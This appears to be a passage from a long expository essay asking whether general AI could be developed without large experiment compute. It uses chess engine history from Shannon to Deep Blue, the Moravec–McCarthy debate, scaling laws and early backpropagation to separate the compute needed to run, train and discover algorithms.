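# Whether general AI can be developed without large-scale computing for experiments, and what chess shows

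## What the question asks, and three different needs for computing power

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, is a computer system that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do, including work nobody prepared it for. The most capable AI systems so far were developed in very large data centres. Their developers used those data centres to train the finished systems and to run a great many experiments to find out which training methods work best. Researchers disagree about whether developing general AI requires so many experiments. Some think a few people could work out the right algorithms by reasoning and running small experiments on ordinary computers. Others think only people who can run many experiments, or very large ones, will find them.

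Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives one of the boldest versions of the first answer. Byrnes expects that intelligence has an undiscovered "simple(ish) core" and that researchers playing with toy models will find it. After that, Byrnes expects, one gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run a system at human level, and getting from the first impressive results to far beyond human ability would take between zero and thirty person-years of work. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reaches nearly the opposite view from the history of language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Josephson argues that the biggest advances in language models needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, and that they account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain in efficiency.

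Chess is the favourite example of people who argue that general AI can be developed by thought, without large-scale computing. In 1997 it took a supercomputer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Yet Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Stockfish 8, a much later chess program (or "engine"), would reach Kasparov's level on a cheap processor from 1994. So the hardware was already good enough, and only the program was missing. Hippke calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that existing machines could do much more if someone knew better algorithms. If this was true of chess in 1994, it may be true of general intelligence now.

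The dispute also matters for policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict both research into better algorithms and the computing power used for training. Limits on chips would also slow the research if good algorithms can only be found through large experiments, but would barely affect it if a desktop computer is enough.

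### Running, training and finding

An algorithm is a procedure spelled out exactly enough for a machine to follow. Compute is computing power, and Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, separates two meanings of the word. It can mean the total number of operations a job takes, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It can also mean the number of operations the hardware can do per second, written FLOP/s. A slow machine can reach a large total if it runs for long enough, but some work needs high speed even though its total is small. ZeRO, a 2020 method for spreading the training of one model over many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop by Barnett's count, but it required hardware capable of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s because testing it took hundreds of chips.

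Developing and running an AI system takes three kinds of compute. The finished program uses running compute when it plays a move or answers a question. The makers of a learning system use training compute once, to fit it to its data or games. Researchers use experiment compute for trials, including failed ones, to find out which algorithm is better.

Llama 3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It does about two operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word it produces, so an answer of a thousand pieces takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the peak speed of a comparable data-centre chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed, one chip could produce the answer in about a second, although in practice several must share the work because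 the model does not fit into the memory of one. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to Josephson. If the chips ran at 35 percent of their peak speed, training used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as producing some fifty billion such answers.

Experiments can take even more compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The share was about 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese firms. If OpenAI's proportion held for Llama, everything besides the final run would come to between 3 and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Experiments probably used less than that, because the total also includes work such as generating synthetic data, and because chips are idle more often during research than during a final run. However, Denain and Wu point out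 that a competitor who learns what works from the leading firm could reproduce its results for a fraction of the original cost.

Developing a single idea can take far less computing power. Nearly all language models are now based on the Transformer, a network design from 2017. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, a millionth of what it took to train Llama. But he counts only published trials, leaving out abandoned attempts, earlier work and later tests at larger scale. Much of the disagreement over experiment compute is about which of these to count.

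A program that runs on a small computer may have needed a larger one to develop. Suppose a chess engine contains a number for the value of an advanced pawn, and its programmer wants to know whether 32 is better than 30. The answer takes up one byte in the finished program, but to find it the programmer has the two versions play each other and compares their ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. A player who leads by *d* Elo points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, which can be distinguished from luck after a couple of dozen games. A lead of two points gives only 50.3 percent. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of games needed, so if half the games end in draws, it takes around 60,000 games before a two-point lead is twice the size of the chance error.

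Suppose the engine owes its strength to two hundred choices of this kind. It may run well on a machine from 1994, but at a minute a game, that machine would have needed more than twenty years to play the tests, not counting those for ideas that failed. Perhaps a strong player could have named the right values by reasoning alone, but the size of the computer that runs the finished program doesn't show whether one could have. The gap between developing a program and running it is clearer with neural networks, which learn their behaviour by adjusting parameters. Hippke notes that creating one takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it.

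### Proof, small trials and large trials

The compute needed to discover a new algorithm depends on how people can show that it beats the old one. They may be able to prove it. Otherwise they have to test it, either at small scale or at the scale they plan to use.

Matrix multiplication is a case where proof alone can show that one method is more efficient than another. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns in the schoolbook way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a formula that multiplies two 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries of those tables can themselves be tables, so the formula can be applied again within each of the seven products, and so on. The number of multiplications then grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, which is about 2.81. Nobody has to time a program to know this,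 because the formula is an algebraic identity and the exponent follows from counting the multiplications.

By 2024, decades of refinement had lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes two proofs that OpenAI released in 2026. The first, released on 2 October, was an AI-generated proof that the exponent is at most 9/4. The second, released on 24 November, was a 111-page proof that no algorithm can have a lower exponent, with the exponent formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Between the two releases, human mathematicians re-proved the October result. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm with an exponent as close to 9/4 as one likes. It follows Strassen's pattern,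 applying a formula for larger blocks repeatedly.

Test runs played no part in establishing this, and they could not have. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because the constant factors in its running time are so large that its slower growth saves no time on matrices of practical size. In a timed test, it would be far slower than an ordinary method. The proof only establishes how the work grows with *n*. An AI system found it, and running that system took compute, but the compute was used for reasoning. OpenAI did not have to multiply huge matrices to see which method finished first.

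Machine learning has a modest counterpart. Nine of the 36 innovations in language-model training that Barnett catalogued took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many innovations of this sort compute exactly the same result as the old method more efficiently, so the trained model is mathematically guaranteed to be no worse, and researchers only have to check the speed.

Most changes to a learning algorithm do alter the result, and usually no theorem can predict how. Unlike a matrix product, "predicts human text well" has no exact definition, because it depends on what people happen to write. Training also makes a very long series of small adjustments to billions of parameters, and mathematicians can rarely work out the result in advance. In an interview with the Poggio Lab, Blaise Agüera y Arcas compares the state of the field to the age of steam engines before statistical physics,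 when engineers could build the engines without knowing the fundamentals. Even the combined effect of known improvements is hard to predict. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several improvements separately, and multiplying the gains together predicted a factor of 21.7, but combining the changes in one model gave only 7.9.

That leaves trials, and the standard way to learn more from small ones is a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. In a simple version, the error is E + a·C^(−α), where C is training compute, E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and the constants a and α determine how large the rest is and how fast it shrinks as C grows. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the formula to their errors and use it to predict the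 error of a large one.

Gundlach and colleagues compare two methods by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's result. A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half the compute. They write the gain as a function f(C), so that the new method with compute C/f(C) does as well as the old one with C. If both methods follow the formula above with the same E, and the new one has the exponent β, then f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α/β). With equal exponents the gain is the same at every scale, so a small trial can measure it in full. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing with compute, and a small trial shows only the start of that growth. Such a method is called a scale-dependent innovation, and the Transformer seems to be one. Describing the same experiments, the research institute Epoch AI reports that the Transformer's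 gain over the LSTM, an older kind of network, was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Even the largest runs in the study used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one modern chip can do in less than an hour, yet the experiments still showed the difference in slope. But the slope might not hold with a million times more compute. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The opposite also happens. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory inside a Transformer, which seemed to offer little when researchers tried it on small models in 2019 but became important once models had grown.

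Researchers mix the two kinds of trial. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes an automated search for better learning methods that tests most candidates on small portions of the training data and gives full-size training only to those that pass. A complete search still took tens of GPU-hours (hours of work for one chip) for predicting how long people watch videos, and thousands for training language models.

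### A core algorithm or a finished system

People also mean different things by general intelligence. Byrnes sets a demanding test: the system should be able to found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. But he expects a few researchers to discover something smaller, the learning algorithm from which such a system could grow. The algorithm can be far smaller than the trained system. The code that defines a Transformer fits on a few pages, while the trained Llama model consists of 405 billion numbers, which no one could have worked out by thought alone. Building the finished system takes data and training compute as well as the algorithm, though Byrnes expects a better algorithm to need very little of either.

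The main evidence for a short core algorithm is the human brain. Its design has to fit into the genome, which is rather small, and people with that one design invented farming, science and computers. This is a fair argument that the algorithm is short, but a much weaker one that it is easy to find, because evolution arrived at the genome through an immense number of trials on living animals. Byrnes likens the search to mathematics, where many proofs look elegant afterwards but took a lot of work to discover. The comparison holds only if a researcher can recognise the right algorithm by reasoning or by testing it on a toy problem, without first training it at full size.

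## Chess programs and the machines they ran on, 1950 to 1997

Most of Deep Blue's basic method had been published nearly half a century before the match with Kasparov. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explained how a general-purpose computer could play the game, while engineers were still building the first such machines.

No machine could play chess perfectly by examining every possible game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly a thousand positions, and there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of forty moves. A machine that examined one game every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to look only a few moves ahead and estimate which side has the better position.

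The formula for that estimate is called an evaluation function. Shannon's example gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It subtracts half a point for each weakness in the pawn structure and adds a tenth of a point for each move the side can make. The value of the position is the difference between the two sides' totals. The piece values came from the experience of chess players, but Shannon called the other two numbers "merely the writer's rough estimate".

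The program uses these estimates to choose a move by a procedure called minimax. It lists its own legal moves, then every reply to each, and so on to a fixed depth, and evaluates only the positions at that depth. It then works backwards, taking the highest value where its own side is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move, because the opponent is expected to choose the reply with the lowest value. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine end positions. After Black's best replies, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Chess programmers call a move by one side a ply, so this is a two-ply search.

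Shannon used the term "type A" for a program that examines every move to the same depth, and he expected such a program to be slow and weak. To look ahead three moves for each side, it would have to evaluate about 10⁹ positions. Even at one microsecond per position, which Shannon considered very optimistic, choosing a move would take more than 16 minutes. The program would also stop its search in the middle of exchanges, and score a position as a queen ahead when the opponent was about to take the queen back.

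A type B program would follow checks and captures until the position was quiet, and skip moves that looked pointless. Strong players work in much the same way. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in one experiment the master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon thought a type B program could play a fairly strong game at about human speed.

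Alan Turing wrote a chess program in the 1940s but had no computer to run it on. He worked out each of its moves himself with pencil and paper (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). The program pushed pawns whenever it could and made useless moves that even a weak player would have avoided. Faults this obvious show up in a single game, so a trial without a computer was enough to find them.

Finding good values for the numbers in an evaluation function takes far more work. In 1950, Shannon suggested a higher-level program that would vary the numbers and keep the ones that won the most games, but he added that such methods did not yet seem very practical. Nobody could use the method until computers were much faster. Even under Shannon's optimistic assumptions about speed, a game between two versions of the program on a type A machine would have lasted about 20 hours, so the 60,000 or so games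 needed to detect a two-point improvement would have taken more than 130 years.

### Alpha-beta pruning

The first great reduction in computation came from skipping positions that could not change the program's choice of move. Suppose that in Shannon's illustration the program has found that White's first move is worth +1, and the first reply it tries to the second move leads to −7. Black can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −7 to White, and the program can reject it without checking the other two replies. If the first reply it tries to the third move also leads to a value below +1, the program can reject that move too. It has then evaluated five positions instead of nine, and its choice is certain to be the same.

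Alpha-beta pruning is named after two bounds that the program tracks as it searches: alpha, the value its own side is already guaranteed, and beta, the most the opponent will allow it. The program can stop searching any line that falls outside these bounds.

At greater depths the saving becomes enormous. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, puts the average number of legal moves at about 35. A full search of six plies, or three moves by each side, then has 35⁶ end positions, about 1.8 billion. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed alpha-beta mathematically in 1975. They proved that with W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, the number of end positions in the best case is

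W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1,

where the first pair of brackets means rounding up and the second rounding down. For 35 moves and six plies this comes to 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749, or about 86,000.

The formula follows from what a program must check to prove that a position has a certain value. To show that White can get at least that value, the program needs only one good move at each of White's turns, checked against every reply by Black. Black has three turns, which makes 35³ end positions. To show that White can't get more, it needs only one good reply at each of Black's turns, checked against every move by White, which adds another 35³. The position at the end of the best line belongs to both sets, so the formula subtracts it once.

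Alpha-beta at best speeds up a six-ply search as much as a machine 21,000 times faster would, but it speeds up a two-ply search only 18 times. Alpha-beta is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, as the Transformer seems to be, but a proof was enough to show this for alpha-beta.

The discovery took hardly any computing either. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, recalled first thinking of the idea at a summer workshop in 1956, where a colleague proposed a chess program that would consider seven moves in each position. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon published a description of pruning in 1958. Early versions kept track of only one of the two bounds and so missed some of the deeper cuts, a flaw that Knuth and Moore corrected in their analysis.

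However, a program reaches the best case only if it tries the best move first in every position, and there is no sure way to identify that move before the search. Programmers improved the order with rules of thumb, such as trying captures first or trying a move that had just refuted a similar line, and they had to test these rules.

In the early 1970s several programmers, among them Jim Gillogly, David Slate and Larry Atkin, found one of the most useful methods by accident. They wanted more control over the search when time was short, so they had their programs search one ply deep, then start again and search two plies, then three, and so on. Marsland reports that early experimenters were surprised to find this often took less time than going straight to the full depth. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, all the earlier rounds together add only about a fifth to the work of the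 last one. They also fill a table in memory with the best moves found so far, and trying those moves first lets the last round prune far more. Discovering this took an experiment, but a small one that anyone with a chess program and a clock could have run.

### From selected moves to all moves

Early chess programs were mostly selective, as Shannon had recommended. Mac Hack, written at MIT in the 1960s, considered a limited number of promising moves in each position, and fewer the deeper it went. It could beat most casual players. Chess, a program that Slate and Atkin developed as students at Northwestern University, also picked out the best-looking moves, and it won the first three American computer chess championships, from 1970 to 1972.

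A program that searches selectively may discard an important move. If it keeps the important move 95% of the time at each ply, it will still miss something in more than a quarter of six-ply lines. A winning queen sacrifice looks like a blunder at first, and Shannon had already warned against discarding such moves too early.

Slate and Atkin rewrote their program in 1973. In an account quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they said that they had "built up profound dissatisfactions" with their way of selecting moves, and that the old code was so disorganised that they had trouble even finding the evaluation function. After a suggestion from Peter Frey, they switched to searching every move, although they considered this "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

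The new version, Chess 4.0, won the 1973 championship after only a few months and with little testing. According to *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (2020), the program tied for third place in a tournament with fifty human players in January 1974. Its results corresponded to a rating of 1736, the level of a decent club player.

That history attributes the switch to the speed of new computers, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the selective Chess 3.6 had already run on the same family of Control Data machines. The Computer History Museum's *Slate and Atkin at the 6th ACM North American Computer Chess Tournament* credits the program's success in the 1970s to efficient search methods running on a supercomputer, which seems closer to the truth. Shannon's estimate of a billion evaluations had assumed no pruning. With alpha-beta, a good move order and a table of earlier results, a full-width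 search had become practical on the fastest machines of the day, though on a slow machine it might still have lost to a selective search.

Slate and Atkin knew every part of their program, Chess 4.5, but they had to run it on a faster computer to learn how much the extra speed would improve its play. In 1976 they moved it to a more powerful Control Data computer and entered it in the second-highest amateur class of a California tournament. It won all five of its games against players rated between 1693 and 1784, which surprised Slate and Atkin as much as anyone.

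Other teams moved away from selective search when they got more powerful hardware. Cray Blitz began as a selective program, but the time it saved by leaving out moves was often not worth the risk. Its developers dropped that kind of selection once they had access to a Cray supercomputer, and in 1983 they won the world computer championship. Marsland remarked in 1991 that almost every method proposed by reputable experts in artificial intelligence had failed at chess, while simple ideas, hard work, public testing and better hardware had succeeded.

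### Belle and the value of depth

Shannon had also imagined a computer with a "chess organ" in place of the usual arithmetic unit. It would have been much faster, but computers cost too much in 1950 for anyone to build one just for chess. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built such a machine, Belle, at Bell Laboratories in the 1970s. Belle began as ordinary software. The Chessprogramming wiki describes how they then added special circuits to generate moves, evaluate positions and store the table of positions. The final machine examined about 160,000 positions a second.

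Belle tied for first place with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left, at the 1980 world computer championship and won the play-off convincingly. Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. One play-off is not much evidence, but Thompson also measured the value of depth by having Belle play against itself.

In the first experiment, published in 1982, Thompson played versions of the same program against each other in matches of 20 games, with one version searching a ply deeper than the other. The depths ranged from three to eight plies. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, gives the average gain as 246 rating points per ply, with no sign of a decline.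 For the second experiment, published in 1983, Thompson and Condon had every version from four to nine plies play 20 games against every other, 300 games in all. The average gain was 217 points.

Monroe Newborn, who organised the American computer championships, suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 points to its rating. Each extra ply multiplied the work by about 5.5, nearly two and a half doublings, so by Newborn's rule it should have added about 250 points. Thompson and Condon found that the rule held between four and six plies, but that ratings grew more slowly at greater depths. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, places the start of the decline beyond seven plies, while Heinz detects a slight hint of it from six. Thompson still estimated, by rough extrapolation, that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

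Matches of 20 games were too short to show whether, or how quickly, the gains were shrinking. The program searching five plies beat the one searching four by 14.5 to 5.5, which corresponds to a lead of about 170 rating points. By Heinz's formula for the chance error, the true lead could have been anywhere from about 20 to about 425 points. Other researchers repeated the experiment with the programs Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk and also found gains of around 200 points per ply, but none of them played more than 80 games per match. Heinz estimates that at least a thousand are needed.

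In 2000 Heinz had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself on ordinary personal computers, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. As the depth increased, the deeper version won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. This established diminishing returns from deeper search with 95 percent confidence, almost two decades after Thompson's first experiment and three years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) put the value of doubling a computer's speed at about 30 points, down from an estimate of 50 points a decade earlier.

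Thompson's experiment was easy to think of, and its design hardly changed in twenty years. Thompson lacked the computing power to run thousands of games with deep searches.

### Deep Blue

In the 1980s, nobody could say confidently how fast a computer would have to be to beat the world champion. At a 1984 panel, Newborn expected a computer to be the unchallenged expert on chess within five years, two other programmers expected this around the end of the century, and Thompson said it was bound to happen eventually. Marsland, another panelist, answered "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known".

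Further experiments left experts divided over how much deeper search would improve chess programs. In 1990 Hans Berliner and colleagues, the makers of Hitech, published more than a thousand self-play games and concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not lead to world championship level in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's group, which had built the rival machine Deep Thought at the same university, projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with much deeper extensions on critical lines, would reach a rating of 3400. Regan judges that the strength of Deep Blue, which grew out of Deep Thought, fell between the two projections. Both groups were extrapolating well beyond the machines they had, and only building a faster one could show which projection was closer.

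In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one original goal of the project behind Deep Blue was to see what would happen if a machine of Belle's class ran a thousand times faster. The 1997 version of Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on average, some 1,250 times as many as Belle. It was an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. The processors searched the first part of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few plies.

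The chip in Deep Thought could only generate moves. It had about 36,000 transistors and took the team six months to design. The new chip had more than a million transistors and took over three years. It was a complete chess machine, with its own evaluation function and alpha-beta search.

By then Hsu's group no longer cared mainly about speed. They tried to build in every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and they added others to address computers' known weaknesses. In ordinary software each additional term slows the search, so a programmer has to weigh chess knowledge against search depth. Deep Blue's chips could compute many terms at the same time, so its evaluation could be far more detailed without the same loss of speed.

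The finished evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, each with its own value. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu set most of these values by hand, working with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They used automatic methods in only a couple of places. One program varied selected values step by step and flagged those that never settled, for the team to review. Another adjusted the values for king safety until the function became better at predicting the moves that masters had played. The team had to rely on a grandmaster's judgement and a modest amount of computing, and made little use of Shannon's idea of keeping whatever values won the most games.

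Hsu, Campbell and Thomas Anantharaman had also brought back some of the selectivity that programmers gave up in the 1970s. When one move was much better than all the alternatives, their program searched it more deeply, because the value of the whole line depended on that move. They called this a singular extension. The reasoning can be done on paper, but searching one line more deeply leaves less time for the others, and programmers can find out whether this improves play only by running the program in games or on test positions.

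### What observers in 1997 could tell from the match

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4 to 2 in 1996. In the rematch in May 1997, he won the first game easily. In the second, he offered a pawn, expecting the computer to take it as chess programs usually did, but Deep Blue continued its own attack. Kasparov was shaken and resigned. The next day, people following the match on the internet showed that he could have drawn the game. He began to suspect that a human player was helping the machine, though Hoekenga notes there was no real evidence of this. Three draws followed. In the sixth game, Kasparov made a mistake in the opening and resigned after 19 moves, losing the match 3.5 to 2.5.

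Deep Blue had shown that a computer could beat the world champion in a match, but it was much less clear whether Deep Blue was the stronger player. If two equal players typically draw half their games, each has a nearly 40 percent chance of winning a six-game match.

Regan estimates playing strength by comparing a player's moves with the choices of Rybka 3, a much later engine. On this measure, Deep Blue played at 2915 in 1996, when it lost, and at 2850 in 1997, when it won, with a margin of error of about 200 points either way. These figures don't show the improvements IBM made between the matches. Kasparov's estimated strength is around 2600 both times, well below his usual rating, although his margin of error is even wider. He may simply have played badly against a machine.

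The match gave even less reason to expect a computer that played chess well to have general intelligence. Kasparov had said in 1989 that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays, but Deep Blue could only play chess. McCarthy compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies for racing.

People who attributed Deep Blue's victory to hardware had a good case. Programs had become stronger for twenty years as computers became faster, and a chart that Regan cites gives Deep Blue's search depth as 13 plies, about the depth at which Thompson had expected a machine to be able to compete for the title. But the match could not show how much of that hardware was necessary. Finding out would have required writing a better program and running it on a slower computer, as others did later. The match also did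 not show that discovering the methods had required a supercomputer. Minimax and alpha-beta were decades old by then, and the 480 chips mainly supplied computing power to run the program.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs from thousands of games played on standard machines. Its top program in the mid-1990s was Chess Genius 3.0, rated above 2400 on a 90-megahertz Pentium. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the top rating on this list rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, with no jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress. Someone who extended the trend in 1997 could have predicted that home computers would soon reach the champion's level. But the association occasionally moved to faster machines while the programs were also improving, so one cannot tell from the list how much of the rise came from better algorithms.

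## The dispute over whether AI was waiting for hardware or for ideas, 1976 to 2012

Chess programmers often worked on the fastest computers of their day, because manufacturers lent them machines for the publicity. Most other AI researchers had far slower ones. In 1976 Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford University's AI laboratory, argued that slow machines were a main reason for the field's disappointing progress. John McCarthy, who directed the laboratory, thought the machines were good enough and the ideas were missing.

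### Moravec's case for faster machines

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, then the usual computer in AI laboratories. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye can take in about ten images a second. Moravec assumed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as detecting an edge, to each point of each image, which makes 10¹⁰ operations a second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-point image. That is about 6,000 operations a second, 1.6 million times fewer than the brain. Moravec lowered his estimate of the gap to a factor of 100,000 because a program could skip parts of the image. But a second estimate, based on the number of neurons in the whole brain and how often they can fire, again gave a factor of about a million.

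Moravec believed that a gap of this size distorted the research. Researchers couldn't run inefficient methods, so they spent their time looking for efficient ones, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". With faster machines they could have tested rival methods against each other and used the results to improve them. Moravec compared this to aviation, where engineers learned most about lift and turbulence after they had engines powerful enough to get crude aeroplanes off the ground.

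He also had a more general reason to think that fast machines make good programs easier to find. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. Suppose a designer must choose each of 20 parts from ten kinds. Trying every combination takes 10²⁰ trials. Perfecting five subassemblies of four parts each takes only 50,000 trials, plus some to fit them together. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design, but a fast machine can make up for that, so having more compute to run a program reduces the number of trials needed to find one that works.

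Moravec was far too optimistic in expecting a million dollars to buy as much processing power as a human brain by 1986. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he put the requirement at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), about a hundred times his earlier figure, and expected home computers to reach it before 2030. A data-centre chip of the kind that trained Llama 3.1-405B can do ten times as many operations a second. But Moravec's figure covers only the computing needed to run a system. He expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own processors, and Meta used about 16,000 chips to train Llama.

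The 1998 paper also explains why AI had made so little progress while computers improved so quickly. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but a typical AI program still ran on about 1 MIPS. As budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The price of 1 MIPS fell from $100,000 in the early 1980s to $1,000 by 1990. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec writes that researchers avoided the subject of computing power, partly because they feared that funders would consider AI impractical.

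After 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and several neglected fields began to produce results. At around 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text, using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP solved an algebra problem that had been open for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS, the same run would have taken almost five years.

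Moravec's best evidence is that chess programs, which had access to the fastest machines, kept improving during the thirty years when the rest of AI stood still. But chess also differs from other problems in having exact rules and a rating scale, and programmers had known since 1950 how to turn extra speed into better play. In 1970 nobody knew what program would make a supercomputer understand a story.

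In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether, if hardware speed mattered so much, the field would have progressed faster by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec considered moving the equipment of 99 percent of AI sites to the remaining 1 percent. This would have given each remaining site a hundred times more power, but he had estimated in 1976 that AI needed a million times more.

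### McCarthy's case for better ideas

McCarthy (2007), in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier, the generation of the PDP-10, were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He argued that if a program needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its designers don't understand the mechanisms the task requires. Chess programs used brute force to make up for this lack of understanding. McCarthy argued that understanding the mechanisms better would let people build programs of human strength that did far less computation.

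McCarthy's example of a missing mechanism came from the board game Go, which computers still played badly in 2007. People divide a Go position into smaller parts, analyse each and consider how they affect one another, while programs treated the position as a whole. McCarthy expected AI research to overcome this "scandalous weakness" eventually. It did in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. However, AlphaGo relied on a large search and on neural networks trained on millions of positions, so it is poor evidence that understanding would remove the need for computing power.

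*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec (1976)* is a 1976 note that answers Moravec more directly. It is unsigned but filed under McCarthy's initials, so he presumably wrote it. According to the note, existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known was "simply false".

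The note then uses Moravec's own numbers to argue against him. If seeing takes a thousand operations per image and each takes the PDP-10 160 seconds, the machine could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. A newer model could do it in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed had been the only obstacle, he could have demonstrated a brute-force vision program by running it slowly.

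This is a good objection to the claim that anyone already had the right program. But it concerns only the computing needed to run a program, and a computer fast enough for that can still be far too slow for the experiments needed to find the program. Testing one change on a hundred images would have taken 37 days of uninterrupted computing, even on the newer machine, and most changes fail.

The two positions are therefore compatible, and the note comes close to accepting both. It argues that existing computers would suffice if people programmed them well enough, but concedes that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec wanted. Moravec conceded less. In *ripples and puddles*, he wrote that the view that hardware is already sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning, but it is preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears supply megabytes of raw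 data every second.

### Backpropagation and the digit reader of 1989

Neural networks are a good test of this dispute because researchers had the main training method more than twenty years before it became dominant in the field. A neural network has layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the total and sends the output to the next layer. Training changes the weights so that the network's final output comes closer to the right answer.

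To train a neural network, a programmer has to know how each weight affects the error. One way is to change each weight slightly in turn, running the network again each time to see how the error changes. With 9,760 weights, this takes 9,761 runs for every training example. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus, and finds the effect of all 9,760 weights with about as much computation as three runs. This is about 3,000 times less computation, and the ratio grows in proportion to the size of the network. Paul Werbos described the method in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

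Anyone can verify the saving on paper, as with alpha-beta pruning, but researchers had to train a network to find out whether repeated small corrections would lead to useful weights on a real task.

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from US mail. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. After three days of training on a workstation, it misread 5 percent of the 2,007 test digits. The training took roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which a modern data-centre chip could in principle do in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

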